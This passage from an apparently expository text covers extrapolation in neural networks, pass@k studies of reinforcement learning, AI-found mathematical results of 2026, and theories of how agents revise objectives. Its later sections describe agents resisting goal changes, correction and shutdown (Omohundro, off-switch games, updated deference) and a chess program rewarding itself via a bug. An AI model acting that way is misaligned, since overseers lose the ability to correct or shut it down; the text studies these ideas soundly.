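Suppose the kitchen robot has timed the kettle with half a litre of water and with a full litre. Estimating the time for 0.75 litres is interpolation, and estimating it for 1.5 litres is extrapolation. When each example consists of several measurements, the range becomes a shape called the *convex hull*. A new case x lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of the training examples x₁ to x_N:

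$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that new cases almost never lie inside the convex hull of the training examples when each example has more than about 100 measurements. A rough calculation suggests why. With 1,000 training examples, a new case has a 99.8% chance of falling within their range on any one measurement. With 1,000 independent measurements, it has a 14% chance of falling within range on all of them, and even then it will almost certainly be outside the hull.

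If the examples are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, their convex hull starts to contain most new cases only when there are about 2^(d/2)/d examples. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples. For small images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each, it is about 10^115.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, because these aren't spread evenly, and the features that a trained network computes from them. Those features might be expected to bring similar images together. With 10 of the network's 512 features, at least 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share fell to 14% for handwritten digits and to 1% or less for photographs.

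In this sense, networks extrapolate nearly all the time, and many of them do it well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether a new case falls inside the hull is a poor guide to how well a network will handle it. A case can fall outside the hull and still be close to known examples. If you join neighbouring hour marks on a clock face with straight lines, for instance, the point on the rim midway between 12 and 1 falls outside the shape but is close to both marks.

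### Along a learned surface

Anyone who knows that the marks lie on a circle can fill in the point between 12 and 1. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, describes this kind of interpolation in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He argues that real data such as handwritten digits occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible images. A network learns the surface and handles new cases by moving along it. Averaging the pixels of two digits gives a blurred double image, but moving along the surface between them passes through shapes that still look like digits.

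On this view, a network does well on tasks similar to its training examples and badly on tasks that need a rule it has never learned. The early failures on ARC-AGI-3, where models mistook new games for Tetris, fit this view. Chollet proposes combining networks with a search over programs, and the Schema harness got much better scores by having a model write each game's rules as a program.

Testing whether a large language model ever leaves its learned surface is hard, because nobody can map the surface independently of the model's answers. If the model solves a strange problem, someone who believes it never leaves the surface can always say that the problem was on it.

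A model that works step by step can also reach new answers by combining familiar steps. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so almost none of their products appear in any text. Long multiplication breaks each product into 400 single-digit multiplications, all of which appear in a school multiplication table.

### Language models as cultural technologies

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, has a different reason for doubting that language models could set themselves new goals. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. They consider it a mistake to treat such a technology as an intelligent agent.

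The view of Farrell and colleagues allows for language models that do more than copy. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, they describe a market price as a summary of economic relations too complex for anyone to grasp. A price can therefore be new and useful to everyone in the market, though the market has no goals. They likewise expect language models to reorganise human knowledge and perhaps reveal connections that no individual has noticed, but to be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data or entirely new.

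People and other animals, by contrast, act on a changing world, revise their models of it and then "design novel goals". A technology that passes on knowledge would be useless if nobody had these abilities. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) similarly compared language models with children, and its subtitle ends with a cautious "(yet)". Henry Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't acquire such abilities, but they deny that making current designs bigger will be enough. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi restated this view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026).

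The comparison works best for a base model, which has learned only to predict what people wrote. Farrell and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning mainly as another way of adding human judgement, through thousands of workers who rate a model's answers. That describes some of this training well, but when a program checks the answers, the model can learn from attempts that no person has written or rated. Researchers can test whether it learns anything new from them.

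### The chance of success in k attempts

A language model assigns some probability to every possible text, so strictly speaking, no training can make it write something it could never have written before. In practice, it matters whether the model would have produced a solution before training in a feasible number of attempts. In this third sense, a model is only interpolating if everything it writes after reinforcement learning is something its base model already had a reasonable chance of writing.

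Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program gives each attempt 1 point if its final answer is right and 0 if wrong. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems that include images when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

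A made-up test with two problems shows how the ranking of a base model and its trained version can reverse as the number of attempts grows. The base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, the model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45% of the problems on average and the base model 11%. If a problem counts as solved when any of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the base model averages about 93% and the trained model 50%.

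| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 54% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues call this a narrowing of the model's reasoning. In one of their training runs, the first-attempt success rate rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could.

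With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. The researchers therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. The programming results are also evidence against guessing, because a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

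*Distillation* trains a small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. The distilled model, by contrast, beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. The study therefore shows only that these models rarely found new ways of reasoning through their own trial and error, not that a network can't acquire them.

### Can training add new solutions?

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia responded in 2025 with *ProRL*, which ran reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks. The small model they trained solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were greatest on tasks where the starting model had been weak.

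*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. Overall pass@256 can therefore fall even while a model is learning to solve new problems.

But failing 256 times doesn't prove that a problem was out of reach. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 23% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256 attempts, even without more training. Another experiment in the same paper is less open to this doubt. When the researchers trained only on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, overall pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

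Later work has measured both gains and losses. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after training with GRPO, a standard method, the model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve, and newly solved 5.4%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary training mainly makes fairly reliable solutions more reliable, and that preserving rare solutions and discovering new ones are separate tasks.

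*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) adds more evidence for sharpening. It concludes that training changed models' final outputs without changing how they internally represented errors in arithmetic. This result covers one kind of reasoning, and a model might still find new solutions by combining representations it already has. By late 2026, there was good evidence that reinforcement learning can add solutions, but also that the usual methods lose about as many as they gain.

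### Why rare solutions stay rare

Yue and colleagues suggest that weak exploration may explain their results. If a solution has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing on each attempt, the chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 attempts is only about 9.5% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). Training usually involves far fewer attempts at each problem, and with eight attempts the chance is about 0.08%.

GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. It adjusts the weights in proportion to

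$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets a value of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so training makes the successful text more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and there is nothing to reinforce.

Text prediction, by contrast, can strongly teach a solution that the model would rarely produce itself. To simplify, suppose a model chooses between one correct solution, with probability p, and everything else. If the solution appears in its training text, the push on that solution's score is 1 − p, the prediction error from the earlier section on learning. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the solution before it can get a reward, so the average push is only p(1 − p).

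When p is 1 in 10,000, the push is 0.9999 if the training text contains the solution and 0.0001 if the model has to find it. This helps explain why distillation worked when reinforcement learning didn't. It also supports the claim that a learner must explore to find its mistakes, unless it is shown the answer.

Practice on easier problems can get around this difficulty. Suppose a proof needs 20 independent decisions, and the model gets each one right half the time. It will find the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success at each decision to 95%, it will find the proof 36% of the time. The training only sharpened skills the model already had, but the model can now regularly find a proof that it would almost never have found before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training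 in stages can take a model beyond its base model.

### Keeping the attempts varied

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's answers more alike, which researchers call *diversity collapse*. Suppose a model uses method A in 60% of attempts, method B in 30% and a wrong method in 10%. A and B each earn 1 point and the wrong method earns 0, so the average reward is 0.9. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the average push on each method's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and 0.9. The push is +0.06 for A, +0.03 for B and −0.09 for the wrong method.

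Method A gains twice as much as B only because the model already tries it twice as often. As training continues, A can displace B. The model then does worse on any problem that only B can solve, even though B never gave a wrong answer in training.

One remedy adds a bonus for entropy, here the variety of the model's output. But most unusual sequences of words are nonsense, so the bonus can also reward nonsense. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lost randomness was only part of the problem.

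Another remedy penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. ProRL used such a penalty and periodically replaced the earlier version with a more recent one. In Yue's experiments, however, a penalty left the first-attempt success rate about the same and made pass@128 much worse. The penalty's effect evidently depends on the details.

Andre He and colleagues proposed in 2025 to give extra reward to correct solutions that the model itself considers unlikely. Other researchers train directly for pass@k, so that a group of attempts earns a reward if any of them succeeds. The value of a small improvement in p is then

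$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With eight attempts, this weight is 0.06 for a problem the model solves half the time and 7.5 for one it solves 1% of the time, so training puts about 120 times as much weight on improving the harder problem.

These rewards still depend on the model finding a correct solution at least occasionally. The method in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* got most of its advantage from retaining the ability to solve problems that the base model could already solve. This is useful, but it is closer to preserving rarely used solutions than to discovering new ones.

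### What AI proved in 2026

The pass@k studies mostly used small models that anyone can download. AI companies' strongest models have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so the answers can't have been in the models' training text.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent slowly falls towards 1 as n grows. According to OpenAI, the prevailing belief had been that such grids were essentially the best possible. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, for some fixed ε above zero.

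*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This value is tiny but constant, which is enough to refute the conjecture. Mathematicians improved the result substantially within weeks (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The OpenAI model improved on Erdős's bound by replacing this number system with a sequence of ever more complicated ones. A mathematician might naturally try one richer system and take more and more of its points, but Will Sawin explains in *Remarks* that this only gives Erdős's bound again. The mathematician would see no sign that changing the system helped.

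The mathematicians disagree about how original this was. Timothy Gowers suggests judging a proof's difficulty by roughly 2^k + t, where k is the length in bits of the hints an expert would need and t is the time the expert would then take. Finding a rare solution is similar, since finding one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is like guessing a hint of about 13 bits. Gowers suspects that fairly short hints would have been enough here, though he calls this speculation. He would still have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

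Arul Shankar credits the model with original and ingenious ideas. He also noticed that it used most of its written reasoning to try to build a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture was true. A system that followed the majority opinion in its training text would have tried to prove the conjecture instead.

Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that the right group of experts could have found the counterexample with a similar amount of work, but they had no particular reason to look. She adds that we can't tell from one success how often AI has offered false proofs. Famous results are therefore a poor basis for estimating a success rate, but this result is still new.

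### A counterexample that fits on three lines

In July 2026 the AI model Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Fortune (2026) traces to the work of Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939. The conjecture concerns formulas that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. If such a formula can be reversed around every single point, the conjecture says that it can be reversed as a whole. Fable's formula takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns these three:

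$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\
&y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)\\
&2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}$$

The *Jacobian determinant*, which measures how a formula stretches space around a point, is −2 everywhere. Because it is never zero, the formula can be reversed near any point. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so that output alone doesn't determine the input. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the example with the proof-checking program Isabelle.

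Fable is unlikely to have found this by blind search. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that all 1,329 possible nonconstant terms in the determinant have to cancel. The formula has at most 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each line. Tao's geometric explanation, which came after the discovery, starts from the fact that a cubic polynomial with three different factors can be split into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, which is where the three inputs come from.

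### New ideas or new combinations?

In August 2026 Anthropic described Claude's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. The person working with it told it to try again, and about 60 subagents then spent a day and a half running numerical checks and reviewing one another's work, and found a new result. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed a "new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

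After 650 failures, Claude doubted it could make progress, and the person's encouragement seems to have helped it continue. This resembles the case of the robot that gave up on its better lighter too early. The model could generate and test many ideas, but a person decided that the search was worth continuing.

In October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts, but the model found hidden connections between old ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), where Alexander Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

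In November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the computer-checked proof has 17 million lines and no human-readable version. So mathematicians know the hypothesis is true but can't yet say how original the proof's ideas are. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight. Their objection is about what mathematicians should want from a proof. A model can find a new solution even if no one understands it.

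These results refute the claim that trained networks can only repeat known solutions. They are less of a problem for Farrell and colleagues, who expected language models to reveal unprecedented connections. But Farrell and colleagues also compare language models to library catalogues, among other things, and a catalogue doesn't follow up a connection with thousands of checks until it has a proof. The comparison also explains little if every successful discovery counts as reorganised human knowledge, because human mathematicians build on earlier work too, so their discoveries would also count.

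The results don't settle the pass@k dispute, which would require testing the base models on the same problems with the same tools and number of attempts. The solution would still be new to mathematics even if a base model occasionally found it.

### Who chose the problem?

People set the goal in the cases where the record is clear. OpenAI's model received the unit distance problem after its training. When Alpöge announced the Jacobian counterexample, he credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. Daniel Litt observes in *Remarks* that human mathematicians choose a few questions out of curiosity, while the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through long lists of problems. The Decoder reports that Tao expects mathematicians to keep deciding which results matter and what goals research should pursue. Gowers thinks AI will soon be good at asking interesting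 questions too.

The OpenAI model changed direction while it worked. At one point its reasoning reads, "Number fields deserve a closer look." This gave it a new subgoal, but the problem it was trying to solve stayed the same. Similarly, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes correct answers more likely but does not change how correctness is tested. A model can therefore find a solution that nobody had thought of without changing its objective.

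## What could lead any agent to revise its objective?

The kitchen robot can learn from a clock that it was wrong about how long the kettle takes to boil, but nothing in the kitchen can show it in the same way that its objective of serving tea is wrong. It might discover that the tea has run out, or that the person it works for hates tea. Either discovery changes the robot's predictions, but if serving tea is its only objective, it will keep that objective.

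Under Bayes' rule, an observation counts for or against a hypothesis because the hypothesis assigns it a probability. A *final preference* is a preference for something for its own sake. It ranks outcomes but doesn't assign them probabilities, so an observation can't contradict it.

David Hume argued in the 18th century that reason alone can never produce a passion. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. If the thesis is right, a very intelligent system whose only goal was to make paperclips would use its intelligence to make more of them rather than conclude that they are pointless.

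### Judging a new goal by the old one

An agent may also have a reason to protect its goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all advanced AI systems will try to keep anyone from modifying their goals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his talk on the paper, he gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would later destroy what it now wants to keep. The agent has to decide whether to accept the change while it still loves books, so it will refuse.

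Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives an early proof of a version of this claim. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when it holds. They considered an agent that can rewrite its own objective at any time. Whether it does so depends on which objective it uses to judge the future, and on whether it foresees that a new objective would change its behaviour.

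Suppose the robot earns 10 points each day it serves tea, and succeeds on 80% of days. Over ten days it expects 80 points. It could rewrite its objective to give itself 10 points a day whatever happens. It would then have no reason to serve tea.

| How the robot judges the future | Keep the objective | Rewrite it |
|---|---|---|
| By whichever objective it will have then | 80 | 100 |
| By its present objective, without foreseeing its own change in behaviour | 80 | 80 |
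| By its present objective, foreseeing the change | 80 | 0 |

The first robot rewrites its objective. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program of this kind that finds a bug in its interface, uses the bug to give itself the maximum score forever, and stops trying to win at chess. The second robot is indifferent, so it might rewrite itself by accident. Only the third has a reason to refuse, and Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind will make only changes that leave its behaviour just as good by its original objective.

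Goal preservation therefore depends on an agent's design, and it has drawbacks. Everitt and colleagues point out that the third kind of agent will resist correction if its developers gave it the wrong objective. It may also stop itself from exploring. A robot that sometimes picks a lighter at random expects those random picks to lower its score, so it might delete the rule that makes it pick at random.

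The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has questioned how general the tendency to preserve desires is. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found that agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards preserving them, but not guaranteed to do so.

### Is it irrational to let a goal go?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object to the instrumental convergence argument for keeping goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but deny that an agent that drops a goal has made a mistake.

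An online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* uses the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and never finishes the wall. Southan and colleagues would say that she never failed to pursue a goal she had, because she worked towards it on the first day and no longer had it on the second.

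A critic in the discussion replied that Marian made her mistake when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one without pressing it. Southan answered that she can look ahead using her present goal while also taking into account that she won't have that goal by then, so the unfinished wall won't be a failure for her.

Another participant described two kinds of agent by what they maximise:

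$$\sum_t V_{\text{now}}(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

Here s is the state of the world at time t, V_now is how much the agent values s by its present goals, and V_t is how much the agent will value s by the goals it has at time t. The first agent presses the button, while the second, like the chess program, would rather switch to a goal that is easy to achieve. The participant expected useful AI systems to be more like the first, because people roughly are. Southan found this plausible, but noted that it relies on assumptions about which agents people will build, whereas Omohundro's argument was supposed to apply to any rational agent.

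Philosophers disagree about similar cases in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes someone who wants an end but doesn't intend the means they believe it requires. They can become consistent by intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means are necessary. The last seems less rational than the other two. But even if they may drop the end without being irrational, this doesn't give them a reason to drop it.

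### Threats and circular preferences

An agent can have a reason to change its goals when others respond to what it wants. Omohundro credits this exception to Carl Shulman. Suppose a rival could gain 10 points by stealing from the agent, which would lose 20. The agent could then retaliate, losing another 5 points and making the rival lose 15. Retaliating after the theft would gain the agent nothing, so the rival expects no retaliation and steals. If the agent visibly changes its goals to include revenge, the rival expects to lose 5 points overall and doesn't steal. The change therefore saves the agent 20 points, as measured by its original goals.

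This doesn't contradict the proof by Everitt and colleagues, because they assume that the agent's environment doesn't react to its self-modifications, and here the rival does. Omohundro later suggested in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) that criminal systems might similarly agree to add obeying the law to their goals so that they aren't locked up.

Reflection alone can also reveal a problem with an agent's preferences. In Omohundro's example, someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They could drive in circles forever, always moving to a city they like better. They can notice the circle without visiting any of the cities. To get out of it, they have to give up at least one of the three preferences, but logic doesn't determine which one.

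### Asking what someone wants

A designer can get around Hume's problem by making the robot uncertain about its objective. In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) states as principles that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, and that human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The person's preferences are then a fact about the world, so the robot can form and test hypotheses about them.

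Suppose the robot is considering clearing old food out of the fridge. This is worth 10 points if the person wants it done and −20 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0. The robot can also ask, which costs 1 point for the interruption, and then do what the person says. If p is the probability that the person wants the fridge cleared, and the person answers truthfully, the average values are

$$\begin{aligned}
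\text{act: } & 10p - 20(1-p) = 30p - 20\\
\text{ask: } & 10p - 1\\
\text{do nothing: } & 0
\end{aligned}$$

Asking is better than doing nothing when 10p − 1 > 0, so p must be above 0.1. It is better than acting when 10p − 1 > 30p − 20, so p must be below 0.95.

| Probability that the person wants it | Act | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −18.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −5 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
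| 0.98 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 0 |

At 0.70, a robot that couldn't ask would clear the fridge, because the expected score of 1 is above zero. Being able to ask raises the expected score to 6.

The robot stops asking once it is confident enough about what the person wants. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.70 that the person wants the fridge cleared, then twice sees them wrinkle their nose at the fridge, which is three times as likely if they want it cleared than if they don't. The first observation raises the probability to 0.875 and the second to 0.955. The robot now clears the fridge without asking, although there is still a 1 in 22 chance that the person doesn't want this. By asking, it would avoid losing 0.91 points on average (20 × 1/22), but it would lose more than that for interrupting.

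### From asking to switching off

The same calculation can apply to an off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. If U is the value of the plan to the person, and the person always decides correctly, the benefit of waiting is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}$$

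In the fridge example, the benefit of asking is the smaller of 10p and 20(1 − p). It is never negative, and it is positive as long as the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. If asking had no downside, the robot would keep asking until it was certain. But the benefit shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain, so even a small downside is eventually enough to stop it from asking.

People also make mistakes. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the person in the kitchen gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the robot should ask only while p is between about 0.27 and 0.89.

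*Updated deference* argues that uncertainty about what people want can't keep an AI system open to correction forever. Once the system has learned all it can about their wishes, it has no reason to defer to them. If it foresees this, it may avoid being shut down now so that it can pursue its final estimate later. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that a system with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational person.

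### Confident and wrong

This would matter less if the robot became confident only when it was right. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how easily a robot can become confident when it is wrong. In the paper's example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the person wants one of two shapes. At one stage, the shape the person wants requires a block at the side, while the other allows one at the side or on top.

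Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for the shape the person wants, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted that shape would always make this move, and someone who wanted the other shape would make it half the time, so Bayes' rule raises the robot's estimate only to 0.4. The robot then completes the wrong shape. If its initial estimate is below one third, no move by the person can prevent this. A robot can avoid the mistake if it considers that the person may be choosing moves to communicate. The side block would then be a clear message, because someone who wanted the other shape could have put the block on top.

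An error in the robot's design can be worse. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a robot whose reward formula has a 10% chance of containing a wrong sign. In the fridge example, this could turn −20 into +20. The robot would then expect at least 10 points from clearing the fridge whatever the person wants, so it would never give up 1 point to ask. It can still be uncertain about what the person wants, but the answer would no longer change what it does.

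In Carey's main example, the faulty formula leads to a loss of 50 points in 5% of cases, and the person can't prevent this by giving orders. Forcing the robot to obey a shutdown command solves the problem, unless the robot can avoid going where the command works.

### Does the robot's objective change?

When the robot learns that someone wants the fridge cleared, it changes its estimate of what that person wants, but not its own objective of satisfying them. The robot has one probability distribution over possible values. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes another way to model a machine that learns values, as a series of agents, each of which chooses the values of the next.

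The objective does change in the second model, but the result by Everitt and colleagues then poses a problem because an agent that judges the future by its present values has a reason to prevent further changes. A robot in an assistance game has no such reason, since learning what the person wants helps it achieve the objective it already has.

Preferences can also change while an assistant is learning about them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows a person to want something different in each round. It gives efficient methods for the person and the assistant to achieve, over many rounds, at least about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. Under a standard assumption, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share.

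However, people's preferences here come from a list fixed in advance, so the assistant cannot influence them. A real assistant could influence what people want, for instance by serving camomile so often that they come to like it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that learning has fundamental limits when later preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

### A goal about something that isn't there

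A failed prediction can affect a goal when it shows that the goal was about something that doesn't exist. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by how atoms move. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case it can no longer use its goal to decide which states to prefer. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis* because an agent's ontology is its model of what exists.

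The agent can't simply keep its old goal, because the goal has no definite meaning in the new model. It has to translate the goal, and de Blanc tested a way of doing this with a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five.

De Blanc's method looks for a translation that makes the two models predict each other's results as well as possible. If U is the old utility function and φ turns each new state into probabilities for the old ones, the new utility function is

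$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \varphi(s' \mid s)\, U(s')$$

where s is a state in the new model and s′ a state in the old one. A computer search matched the two ends with each other and translated the new middle position as about half the old second position and half the old third. The agent should therefore still stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

The same translation changes other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, that position would still be worth 1, but the new middle position would be worth about 0.5. That value comes from the translation method, which de Blanc describes as ad hoc and impractical for large models, and nothing in the corridor shows that it is correct.

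The closest case to the argument about objectives is an agent that explores, observes something its model can't explain, and ends up with a different goal. Designers could avoid this change by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because those stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers care about the world and the agent might manipulate the signal.

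### Rewards chosen from outside

Animals didn't choose to like sugar. Evolution favoured ancestors that liked it, and in 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto turned this idea into a method for designing rewards. They distinguished *fitness*, which measures how well an agent's whole life went, from the reward that the agent learns from along the way. The best reward function is

$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h_r)\big]$$

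where h_r is the life history of an agent that learns from reward function r, F is the fitness of that history, and the average covers the environments in which the agent might live.

The best reward isn't always fitness. In one simulation, agents lived on a small grid with two boxes, and only food increased their fitness. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first half of an agent's life. The best reward functions also rewarded opening boxes, so the agents practised this skill before it was useful, and to an observer they would seem to enjoy playing with the boxes.

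Such a process can also work during an agent's life. In 2018 Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Singh trained Atari agents with an intrinsic reward that changed as the agents learned. The agent first changed its policy to earn more of the combined game and intrinsic reward. The method then calculated how a small change to the intrinsic reward would have affected the new policy's game score, and adjusted the reward in the direction that would have raised the score.

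These methods explore by trying out different reward functions and moving towards those that lead to higher fitness. The agents don't need to reflect on their rewards or want to change them. Developers do something similar when they adjust a reward and retrain a model. In all these cases, the measure of success stays the same while the agent's reward changes. A farsighted agent that wanted to keep its current reward would have a reason to resist this process.

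### Preferences that follow experience

Active inference offers another way for an agent to revise its objective. It represents preferences as probabilities, so researchers can design agents that use Bayes' rule to update their preferences from experience, just as they update ordinary beliefs.

The simplest way for an agent to revise its preferences is to count how often it experiences each outcome. Suppose a robot can spend the night in the hall or the kitchen and starts with a count of 1 for each. After eight nights in the hall, the counts are 9 and 1, so its preferred probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The hall now has an advantage of ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, so the robot will choose it even more often. The robot prefers the hall because it has got used to it, without having discovered anything good about it.

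In 2021 Noor Sajid, Panagiotis Tigas and colleagues tested agents that learned preferences in this way, without any reward. In stable environments the agents formed definite preferences and acted on them. When the environment kept changing, their preferences stayed uncertain and they kept exploring. Exploration influences which preferences such an agent learns, since it can become familiar only with places it has visited.

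This rule would be dangerous if it applied to every preference. An animal might start with preference counts of 99 for being fed and 1 for being hungry. After 100 hungry days, the counts would be 99 and 101, and the animal would slightly prefer hunger. Real animals don't come to prefer starving, so some of their preferences must resist this kind of learning.

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, connect those preferences with staying alive. A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself, so food is good for it whether or not anyone designed it to want food. They discuss robots whose habits of moving and sensing would sustain themselves in a similar way. These habits might give the robots values of their own. They think active inference could help model this, but they know of no such model yet.

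### Rats that have to taste the food

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine showed that although hunger makes food more attractive, it doesn't always make a rat work harder for a food it knows how to get. In experiments that Balleine published in 1992, rats that weren't hungry learned to press a lever for a new food. When the rats were later hungry, they could press the lever again, but it no longer produced food, so they couldn't learn anything new about the reward during the test.

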